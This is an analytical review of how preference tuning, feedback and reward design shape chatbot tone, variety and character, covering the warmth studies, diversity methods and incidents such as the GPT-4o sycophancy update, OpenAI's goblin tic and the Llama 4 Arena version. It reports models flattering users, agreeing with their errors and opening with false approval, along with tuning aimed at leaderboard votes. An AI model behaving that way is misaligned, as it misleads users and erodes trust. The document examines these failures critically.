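The comparison with cold rewrites is the most important because it used the same conversations and a similar training procedure. The preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes this control for only two models, and the final version adds GPT-4o.

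The main doubt is about what "warmth" includes, since the rewrites aimed for validating language as well as empathy, inclusive pronouns and informal language. A model that learns to validate users will agree with some of their mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because errors also rose when users expressed no opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. They also compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so GPT-4o may have softened some facts without anyone noticing. Training on warm answers that correct the user would show whether friendliness without validation reduces accuracy.

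It is not yet known whether RLHF would have the same side effect. The researchers suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, and they mention a flattering update that OpenAI withdrew. But raters can also penalise errors they notice, which isn't possible when fine-tuning on fixed answers. In the controlled test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more agreeable answer only about half the time. If developers collected feedback from such people, the pressure toward agreement might be weak.

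### From small runs to finished models

When researchers tune a model on feedback that favors happy continuations and its continuations become happier, the feedback is almost certainly the cause. The balanced Stack data and the artificial pairs provide stronger evidence because the researchers changed only the preferences, and the length of answers or the reward model's scores for formatting changed accordingly. The shop experiment provides weaker evidence because it used only one kind of reward. The warmth experiment shows what else can change along with a model's tone, but not whether raters' feedback would have produced that tone.

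The size of each effect is much less certain, because reinforcement learning can give different results from one run to the next, even with the same settings. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their results because they had no estimate of how much their models would vary if retrained. A difference of one or two points between the length-only reward and a real reward model therefore means little. The warmth result is more reliable, because it appeared in five models from different developers.

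Most of these models had between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters, and their reward models were small too. A larger reward model might learn to recognise a useful answer and rely less on its length. But companies may train for longer and in more rounds than these researchers could afford, which can amplify any remaining biases. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the small runs could overstate or understate the biases in companies' models.

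The tasks also differ greatly from ordinary conversation. Twenty-four tokens are too few to set up a joke, and a Reddit summary isn't meant to contain one. The raters who taught GPT-2 to be cheerful were told to look for cheerfulness, whereas an ordinary annotator looks for a helpful answer and may reward or punish its tone without thinking about it. The WebGPT runs and those by Kirk and colleagues did use human choices of this more general kind, but the researchers measured length and variety, not warmth or humour. None of these experiments trained a model on people's ordinary judgements of helpfulness and tracked how often it joked during training. Since 5,000 choices were enough to change GPT-2's tone, a first experiment of this kind wouldn't need to be very large.

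## Attempts to restore variety and to train a chosen character

Attempts to make chat models more varied also provide evidence about what made them repetitive. A new prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so if it brings back jokes the model had stopped telling, tuning had only made those jokes unlikely, not removed the model's ability to produce them. If some kinds of preference tuning make a model more varied, the usual loss of variety must depend partly on which preferences developers train on.

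### Asking for several answers at once

In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a coffee joke tells the same mugging pun each time. The method of the same name puts the instruction "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" before the request. The model then tells five different jokes in one answer, including one about cold brew being coffee that took a gap year to find itself. It also writes a number next to each joke, but these numbers don't measure how often it would tell each joke if asked directly. The highest is 0.18, and the list leaves out the mugging pun, which the model told all five times when asked directly.

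The researchers' explanation is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. When the request is for a joke, that response is one particular joke, but when it is for several jokes with their probabilities, the response is a varied set close to what the model learned in pretraining. Long lists lower the quality, so the researchers ask for only a few answers at a time, five for creative tasks, and repeat the request until they have enough. Users can get more unusual answers by asking only for those with a probability below some limit.

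In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and more capable models benefited more. Tuning therefore seems to have hidden much of the variety without erasing it. These results don't show that raters' preference for familiar answers caused the loss of variety, because SFT on a narrow set of examples could also have made the other jokes less likely.

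A list also discourages repetition, because the model can see the jokes it has already told. Even a model that gave every user the same five jokes would look much more varied than one that told only the mugging pun. The comparison with direct requests therefore can't show whether the probabilities add anything. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested this by asking Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o for all the answers they could think of, with and without probabilities. Their score adds up the quality of all the distinct answers, as rated by a reward model, and divides by the highest possible total. These are the scores for up to 200 answers to open-ended prompts:

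| Model and place of the instruction | List only | List with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, user's message | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, system prompt | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The original method puts its instruction in the system prompt, where asking for probabilities helped slightly. A plain request for a list in the user's message did better than the system prompt with or without probabilities. The test isn't entirely fair to Verbalized Sampling, which is meant for short lists and works best with stronger models than these. Still, someone who wants ten coffee jokes can probably get most of the benefit by asking for a list of ten.

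Asking for a list lowers the quality of the answers. Liu and colleagues also collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user requests, choosing at random among 18 open models. When they asked for one answer at a time, about 14 of the 50 were distinct, and average quality was 4.9 out of 10. When they asked for as many as possible at once, about 28 were distinct, but average quality fell to 3.7. Answers later in a list tended to be worse. On another set of prompts, listed answers were about two thirds shorter than single answers, so lists suit titles and one-line jokes better than stories.

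Prompting also doesn't restore all of the lost variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". An AI model labelled each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other attributes, and the researchers measured how widely the labels varied. Tuned models' stories were still less varied than base models' when the tuned models were asked to brainstorm first or to write several different stories in one conversation. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models mostly wrote less varied ones. Some of the remaining gap may not be worth closing, since base models often wander off the subject.

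### Training on good answers that are rare

Other researchers change the preference data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the standard DPO objective but choose its pairs differently, a method they call DivPO. Suppose a model has produced these six answers to a request for a coffee joke (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Reward | Probability under the model |
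| --- | --- | --- |
| The mugging pun | 10 | 40% |
| A pun on "latte love" | 8 | 15% |
| Cold brew on a gap year | 8 | 2% |
| Decaf support group | 6 | 1% |
| A pun without its punchline | 4 | 12% |
| A coffee recipe | 2 | 3% |

Developers commonly pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. In this example, that would train the model to give the mugging pun rather than the recipe. The model already gives the pun most often, so this training would make it more repetitive.

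DivPO first selects a band of good answers and a band of bad ones. Each band's width, ρ, is a percentage of the reward range. The rewards here run from 2 to 10, so with ρ at 30% each band is 2.4 points wide. Three answers score at least 7.6, and DivPO chooses the rarest of them, the cold brew joke. Two score at most 4.4, and it rejects the more common one, the pun without its punchline. The model therefore learns to tell a rare joke that is nearly as good as the one it tells most often, and to avoid a common bad one. With ρ at 50%, the good band would also include the decaf joke, which is even rarer but scores lower.

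The researchers first tested this on a simple task, in which Llama 3.1 8B invented a person's name, birthplace and job. Before training, the name Astrid came up more than 10% of the time. Averaged across the three attributes, the number of distinct values was 24% of the number of valid answers. Online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training, lowered this to 8.5%, while online DivPO raised it to 54%. The abstract describes this as 45.6% more diversity than DPO, but that is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO produced about six times as many distinct values. The reward model gave the answers from all three models almost the same score.

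The two runs started from the same model and used the same DPO objective, so the choice of preference pairs determined whether tuning narrowed or widened the range of the model's answers. Preference tuning doesn't have to make a model repetitive, though it tends to do so when developers reward only quality.

The evidence on stories is weaker. The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO, but that figure comes from lists of five keywords for a story, and the reward model's score was 6.4% lower. For full stories, the tuned models again supplied only keywords, and the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each set:

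| Source of the keywords | Distinct words across 16 stories | Reward model's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At ρ = 30%, the stories had 15% more distinct words than with DPO and scored about 2% lower. But a wider vocabulary doesn't guarantee different stories, as Olmo 3 showed. The same reward model chose the training pairs and graded the results, so human readers might not agree that quality held up.

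### Giving original answers more weight

Developers can also keep the pairs and change how much the model learns from each. According to Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this method to make creative writing more varied with little loss of quality. They multiplied each pair's DPO loss by a score for how much the preferred answer differs from the other preferred answers to the same prompt. A pair whose winner scores 0.8 counts four times as much as one whose winner scores 0.2, so the model learns less from a pair won by a familiar joke.

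Ismayilzada and colleagues extend the weight to four properties:

weight = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality.

Each λ sets the weight given to its property. Novelty depends on how far apart in meaning an answer's words are, compared with other preferred answers. Surprise is high when another language model assigns the answer a low probability, which is nearly the opposite of the familiarity that typicality bias rewards. The quality score comes from a reward model.

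The researchers collected more than 200,000 human answers to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as finding unusual uses for an object. At least two people rated each answer for creativity. The researchers turned part of this data into 42,058 pairs in which the answer rated more creative is the preferred one. Even ordinary DPO on these pairs, after a round of SFT, produced more novel, varied and surprising answers than GPT-4o and the other existing chat models tested. Most annotators are asked to judge helpfulness, so this result suggests that what raters are asked to look for matters a good deal.

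Most of the models trained with weights did better still on these measures. Giving weight to quality raised the quality score but lowered the score for the property it was combined with. On a separate benchmark, the SFT model had higher quality but lower novelty than the weighted models. In a blind test, people found the version weighted for everything except quality more creative than all four baselines, including GPT-4o. But that test had only 320 comparisons, or about 16 for each pair of models, and covered four sentence-completion prompts.

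The researchers also noticed that the creativity-trained models were more likely to write toxic or unsafe answers without being asked. This may be partly because the training data includes tests of "malevolent creativity". They trained only on samples whose raters fully agreed, which probably excludes many answers that divide people, much as HelpSteer3's filter does.

### Preserving the base model's range of subjects

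Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss during SFT, without using preference data. They treat writing a story as two steps, choosing what it is about and then telling it. If z stands for the subject, x for the prompt and y for the story, then

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z), summed over all subjects z.

R is the model's distribution over subjects, and Q is how it writes about a given subject. SFT is meant to improve Q, but if many of the example stories are about lighthouses, it also changes R.

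The researchers keep the two apart by adding short notes on topic, genre, events and characters to the start of each pretraining document. The model learns to write such notes and then a text that fits them. During supervised fine-tuning, each example answer also has notes, but the training loss ignores them, so the model learns how to answer from notes without being trained to prefer their subjects. When someone later asks for a story, the model writes its own notes first and then the story.

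On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the standard SFT model and the base model. Across the experiments, the loss of variety was up to six times smaller than with standard SFT, and the researchers report a better trade-off between variety and quality. They also found that standard models became less varied when trained on more SFT examples or fitted more closely to them. This supports the evidence from Olmo 3 that SFT can cause much of the narrowing before preference training begins. The main drawback is that developers have to include the notes in pretraining, so they can't simply apply the method to a finished chat model.

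Other methods draw on an existing base model. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses supervised training to teach a chat model to mark certain passages as creative and write them more like a base model would. Annotators rated the resulting stories more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training a base model on creative writing, then restoring its ability to follow instructions using the difference between the original chat model's parameters and its base model's. Scaling this difference controls how much of the post-training returns.

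### Rewards for better creative writing

Reward training can also improve creative writing, at least according to the judges used. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen base model a small amount of supervised fine-tuning and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward came from another Qwen model, trained on the human verdicts and comments in HelpSteer3, which compared answers and gave reasons for its choice.

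They trained two versions of this judge. One earned a reward for choosing the answer that people chose, while the other also had to give reasons that matched theirs. The scores on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a public benchmark, were:

| Training | Creative-writing score |
| --- | --- |
| SFT only | 41.1% |
| SFT, then reward for matching people's choices | 62.0% |
| SFT, then reward for matching their choices and reasons | 69.1% |

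An AI judge scores the benchmark, so these figures don't show how much human readers would like the writing. The researchers attribute the last gain to the prompts' requirements, such as a word limit or something the text must include, because a judge that checks its reasons is less likely to overlook them. The improvement may therefore come more from following instructions than from better prose. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the model's answers became more alike.

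The judges' reasons show that a reward can drift from human taste while its verdicts still look accurate. After training on choices alone, 62% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. Reasons about style alone also became more common. Before training, the judge's reasons covered about 24% of the points people made about creative writing. This fell to 17% after training on choices alone, but was 25% after training on reasons too.

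*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as New Year, with an AI judge supplying the reward and human experts assessing the results. For common occasions, the experts rated 57.6% of the original model's greetings excellent, compared with 90.0% after SFT and 95.0% after reinforcement learning without SFT. For less common ones, such as buying a new car, the figures were 53.8%, 86.2% and 92.4%. SFT alone therefore achieved most of the gain that reinforcement learning did. Creativity made up only 30% of the rubric, the same share as language quality, and a model could score well by repeating a few good greetings.

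A single reward can also conflate writing quality with meeting the prompt's requirements. *RLMR* (2025) combines a reward model for writing quality with a second model that checks whether an answer meets those requirements, and adjusts the balance between them during training. This could keep a well-written sonnet with 13 lines from getting the full reward, but it wouldn't make the model's sonnets more varied.

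### Writing down a character

Developers can also choose a personality in advance and train a model to have it. Anthropic described an early version of this in a 2024 post about the character of its Claude 3 models. Researchers wrote a list of traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude then wrote messages relevant to a trait, answered each message in several ways, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings. People didn't rate the answers, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour. Anthropic has since set out the character it wants in a longer constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why.

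*Open Character Training* (2025) applies a similar process to three open chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with 11 different personas, one of them humorous. It has three stages:

- People write a constitution for the persona. For a humorous one, it might say that the assistant enjoys wordplay, looks for the absurd side of ordinary problems, and drops the jokes when someone is upset.
- A model with the constitution in its prompt answers a range of requests, and the model being trained answers them without it. DPO treats the first answer in each pair as the preferred one.
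- The trained model writes about its own character, and developers use this text for another round of SFT.

Human judgement enters this process through the constitution, so people don't need to rate individual jokes. The technique is still preference tuning, but a model's playfulness may reflect a sentence its developers wrote more than the taste of any raters. The three open models had already been through ordinary post-training, however, so their new personas were added to whatever style that training had produced. OpenAI's Nerdy personality for ChatGPT is another example of a character chosen in advance.

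A constitution can also specify when a trait is appropriate, which a rater can't do by voting for a response that contains a pun. But a model will reliably learn to keep jokes out of condolence letters only if some of the training requests involve sad occasions.

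## Style changes in products people use

A developer who defines a model's personality in advance still needs a way to reward responses that match it, and that reward can reinforce habits nobody asked for. This happened with ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the company's explanation of how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

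### The goblins

Users complained that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but users and employees noticed a much bigger one with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

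A second investigation found that the creatures clustered in answers to users who had chosen Nerdy, one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt told the model to be a playful, wise mentor who enjoys the world's strangeness and deflates pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response (66.7 / 2.5, divided by 33.3 / 97.5). Training may not explain all of the difference, because the prompt encourages whimsy and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

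OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to look for a cause in training. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that models had produced during reinforcement learning with other answers to the same task. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score answers with either word higher.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of answers, and OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the reward were equally likely to favour or disfavour creatures in each dataset, it would favour them in 16 or more of 21 about one time in 75. That would be modest evidence by itself, since OpenAI was searching its reward signals for one that stood out. Together with the concentration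 of goblins in Nerdy answers, it makes a good case that this reward was involved.

It is less clear that the reward favoured creatures as such. It was meant to favour playfulness, and an answer that compares a software bug to a goblin is probably more playful in other ways than one that just calls it a bug. The word "goblin" could have spread because it tended to appear in jokes that scored well. Rescoring the same answers with "goblin" changed to "nuisance" would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

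OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions of creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if goblins initially appeared in 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 7,800 others, and the first rate tripled to 3 in 100, the second would rise to about 3 in 7,800. Training would produce this pattern if it raised the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount everywhere, which is plausible when the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. Something else in the same training could also have raised both rates. A matching run without the Nerdy reward would show whether the reward was responsible, but OpenAI doesn't mention one.

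The habit also spread through reused answers. Developers often save answers a model writes during reinforcement learning and use them as SFT examples. OpenAI describes a loop in which it rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, and the model began to produce the tic more often. Some of those answers then went into the SFT data, which made the tic even more common. OpenAI searched the SFT data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, but its answers mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4's did.

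Removing the reward would not have been enough, because a new model could still learn to mention goblins from old answers, just as some models may have learned to write about the lighthouse keeper Elias.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing creature words. Mentions of creatures then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI attributes to retiring Nerdy. Nerdy had produced two thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have reduced them sharply even if the model hadn't changed. The fall therefore doesn't show that the changes to training worked.

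GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the public could read the instruction on GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it. It appeared twice in the prompt and banned mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblins back.

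Filtering out particular words can lead a model to substitute similar ones. When researchers banned the character names that models used most, the models repeatedly used new ones instead. A model rewarded for mentioning whimsical creatures might similarly replace goblins with otters. Removing that reward is the better remedy, provided no other reward has the same bias.

The goblin references made the models both more playful and more repetitive. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming. A rater who saw one in a comparison might well have chosen that response, but the references became a problem because users kept seeing them.

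OpenAI doesn't mention human judgements in its explanation of the Nerdy reward, or say what produced the scores. They may have come from an AI judge that compared answers with a description of the personality, or from a reward model trained on people's choices. The case is good evidence that a reward for playfulness can produce a verbal tic, but not that human raters like mentions of goblins.

### Why character training can fail to spread

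Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports nearly the opposite problem at Anthropic, where efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In May 2026, Anthropic reported better results with some methods. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, but training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved its behaviour even on tests that looked nothing like that material. Anthropic's impression was that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing examples alone. These results concern ethical conduct and may not apply to tone.

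The spread of goblins may conflict with Lindsey's observation less than it seems to. Goblin mentions rose in relative terms in responses without the Nerdy personality, but those responses still averaged only about 1/78 as many as responses with it. In absolute terms, the change was mostly confined to that personality.

A model can also carry a word between contexts more easily than a character trait. "Goblin" is the same word in an answer about tax as in one about dragons, but open-mindedness takes different forms in an argument about religion and a code review. A model can learn to use the word without learning anything that would help it be open-minded.

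Companies also notice an unwanted habit when it spreads and a desired trait when it fails to spread. If the Nerdy personality had picked up a different tic that stayed within it, few people would have complained and OpenAI would have had little reason to write about it. These cases therefore don't show how often a trained style spreads, so a developer who trains one personality has to test the others too.

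### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the clearest case in which ordinary users' feedback seems to have changed a product's tone. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline and describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

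OpenAI said in a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called that statement "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, which he compared to the reports engineers write after an outage.

In the second statement, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

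An example with invented numbers shows how a minor signal can have this effect. Suppose that a tenth of the starting model's answers are flattering, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than a plain one, and that the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. With the primary signal alone and β at 0.05, the idealised formula for preference tuning reduces flattering answers to 1.5%. Now suppose the thumbs signal gets a fifth of the total weight. The combined gap is

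0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.02,

and flattering answers rise to about 14%. The primary signal still has four times the weight of the new one, but its objection to flattery was mild and the users' liking for it was strong.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also found that memory made flattery worse in some cases. To isolate the effect of the thumbs data, OpenAI would have to compare the update with a version trained without that data, and it hasn't published such a comparison. It also isn't clear how new the signal was. In its first statement, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as something it regularly uses to teach its models, but in the second it describes them as an additional reward in this update. Both can be true if it had previously used the ratings in another way.

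OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the automated test results were generally good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They hadn't been asked to look specifically for flattery, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

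The users and the testers may both have been right. Praise can be pleasant in one answer but tiresome when every idea gets it, and OpenAI's testers may have been more likely to tire of it because they spend a lot of time with each new model.

Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that paid raters make. In the controlled experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more agreeable of two answers only about half the time, but they were reading replies to someone else's opinion of modern art. ChatGPT's users rate replies to their own opinions, which may make agreement more attractive. They also choose when to give a rating, and those who give one may have different tastes from those who don't.

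OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat personality problems as reasons to block a release. It also said that a single default personality couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, so it would offer several. One of these, Nerdy, was added later and helped to create the next tone problem.

### The Llama 4 model that Arena voters liked

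Earlier in April 2025, Meta had released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, enough for second place. But the score came from an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. The experimental model wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis. The Arena team said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. When the team added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it ranked about 32nd.

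The experimental version's style fits what Arena voters are known to reward, such as length and formatting. But style may not explain the whole gap between second place and 32nd, because the two versions may have differed in other ways, and Meta didn't publish how it trained the experimental one. Its wins also don't show that voters liked the emojis, since Zhang and colleagues found that Arena voters didn't share GPT-4 Turbo's preference for them.

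The case shows that a leaderboard can give a developer a reason to build a version of a model with a different style from the version it releases. Arena voters also see that style only briefly, so they may not tire of it as daily users would.

### GPT-5 and the complaint of coldness

Users had the opposite complaint about GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model after GPT-4o. They found it cold and formal after its release in August 2025, and many wanted the older model back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* compares their reaction with a mock funeral that fans had held less than two weeks earlier for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One mourner there wondered whether "everything I am is downstream of listening to" the model. The GPT-5 launch suggested that such attachment was common enough for AI companies to plan for, though the funeral had seemed eccentric at the time.

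On 15 August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because of feedback that it felt too formal. The company promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start" rather than flattery, in a post reproduced in Dataconomy's *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (2025). Nick Turley, an OpenAI vice president, told journalists that the original GPT-5 had been "just very to the point". Sam Altman also said users would soon be able to adjust ChatGPT's style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*.

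OpenAI didn't say in its announcement why GPT-5 was cold, or whether it had added the warmth through training or through the system prompt. It may have overcorrected for the flattery of GPT-4o. Some of the early disappointment had nothing to do with tone. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that the system for choosing between models had failed for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users were also comparing a new model with one they had grown used to, so even a neutral manner could have felt like a loss.

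According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI said its internal tests showed no more sycophancy than with the earlier GPT-5 personality. This matters because training for warmth has raised error rates in experiments. But the announcement gave no figures and did not describe the tests, so it is hard to judge what they could have detected. Some users were already objecting to the friendlier tone when Tom's Guide covered it.

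CIO and Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, about six months after this dispute, despite protests from people attached to its personality. OpenAI had said when it launched GPT-5.1 that it would give clear notice before retiring models and let people compare the old with the new.

### Adjustments in 2026

Over the following year, OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's style in response to complaints, and usually described the result in more detail than the method. In March, it released GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* quotes the company admitting that the previous version could sound "cringe", for instance by making unwarranted assumptions about a user's emotions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says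 that the update directly reflects user feedback and that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks.

The May update, GPT-5.5 Instant, was meant to give shorter answers with less formatting, fewer follow-up questions and no gratuitous emojis, while keeping ChatGPT's warmth. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) compares the old and new models' answers to a user who asks whether their algebra looks okay. The algebra is wrong, but both models begin by saying it is correct and point out a problem only when they check the solution. OpenAI presents the pair as evidence of better reasoning, since only the new model finds the actual error. The old model also uses a pointing-hand emoji to introduce advice. The pair therefore also shows that a model can stop using emojis and still open with approval, though one example can't show how common such openings are.

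In June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant again and described it as "more fun to talk to". *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model also became better at following several requirements at once and at understanding the purpose of a question. Either improvement might make conversations more enjoyable, even if the model doesn't joke more.

Some apparent changes in style may not be changes in the model. In August, a TechRadar writer noticed that ChatGPT had started to swear, and found colleagues and Reddit users who had noticed the same thing. In his article, *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, he describes a chat about a television series in which ChatGPT was the first to use the f-word, though he had already written "God damn". ChatGPT might have matched his tone and gone a step further. A few anecdotes can't distinguish this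 from new training, a new prompt or something ChatGPT had remembered about the user.

The most clearly explained recent change is a very small one. In December, users complained that ChatGPT no longer addressed them by name. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had overcorrected when it instructed an earlier model to use names less often, and that it was releasing a fix. If "instructed" means a line in a prompt, neither raters nor rewards caused this change, though it would look much the same to users as a change caused by training.

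OpenAI has also changed the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 version centres on five values and drops most of the rules about style. Fewer rules may suit a product with several personalities, but they give outsiders less to compare a model's tone with. In 2025, people could point out that GPT-4o's flattery broke a written rule.

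### Raters, clicks, votes and designed rewards

The main cases involve different kinds of feedback, and in each of them outsiders could examine something different:

| Case | Feedback involved | What outsiders could examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users' thumbs ratings, added to other rewards | Answers from the few days it was in use |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Votes on a public leaderboard | Over 2,000 published contests, and the downloadable version |
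| GPT-5, August 2025 | Users' complaints, which staff acted on | Answers from before and after the change |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | A reward for one personality, from an undisclosed source | The models' answers and the Codex prompt |

None of the explanations lists paid raters as a cause, although people usually mean paid raters when they blame human feedback for a chatbot's manner. Paid raters may still have played a part. OpenAI doesn't say what GPT-4o's primary reward signal consisted of, but if it came partly from paid raters' choices, those raters had been restraining the flattery that users' clicks then encouraged. Paid raters could also have contributed to slower, less noticeable changes that nobody investigates, such as longer answers, which are less likely than a sudden failure to have a recent, identifiable cause.

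A thumbs-up can feed directly into training without anyone deciding whether the user's reaction was a good guide, whereas staff can weigh a complaint against other goals before they change anything. People also tend to complain about habits that have built up over many conversations, such as overfamiliarity or mentioning goblins, which ratings of single answers miss. But complaints overrepresent people who feel strongly. The swings from too warm to too cold and back may partly reflect different groups of users complaining in turn, each about a tone the others liked.

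A designed reward lets developers train for a trait that ordinary ratings rarely capture, and the Nerdy reward did make the models more playful. But if a single AI judge produced its scores, that judge's bias alone could have spread the mentions of goblins. Human raters would still have posed a risk, because any taste that most of them shared could have spread in the same way.

### What company accounts leave out

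Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published more about such failures than its competitors. Other companies may have found similar habits and fixed them without an announcement, so OpenAI's models aren't necessarily more prone to them. Companies also have reasons to explain some failures and not others. OpenAI had little choice but to explain the goblins, which were funny, and the flattery, which was already public. Companies don't face the same pressure to explain a habit that users don't notice or that makes them use the product more.

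Outsiders can check only some of what companies say about their models. They could read the Codex prompt, and they can count mentions of goblins in the output of any model OpenAI still offers. However, ChatGPT adds its own system prompt and memory, so a model may behave differently there than when developers access it directly. Outsiders can't check that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses, because only OpenAI can see that traffic. They also can't repeat tests on the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was in use for less than a week, or on the experimental version of Maverick, which Meta never released.

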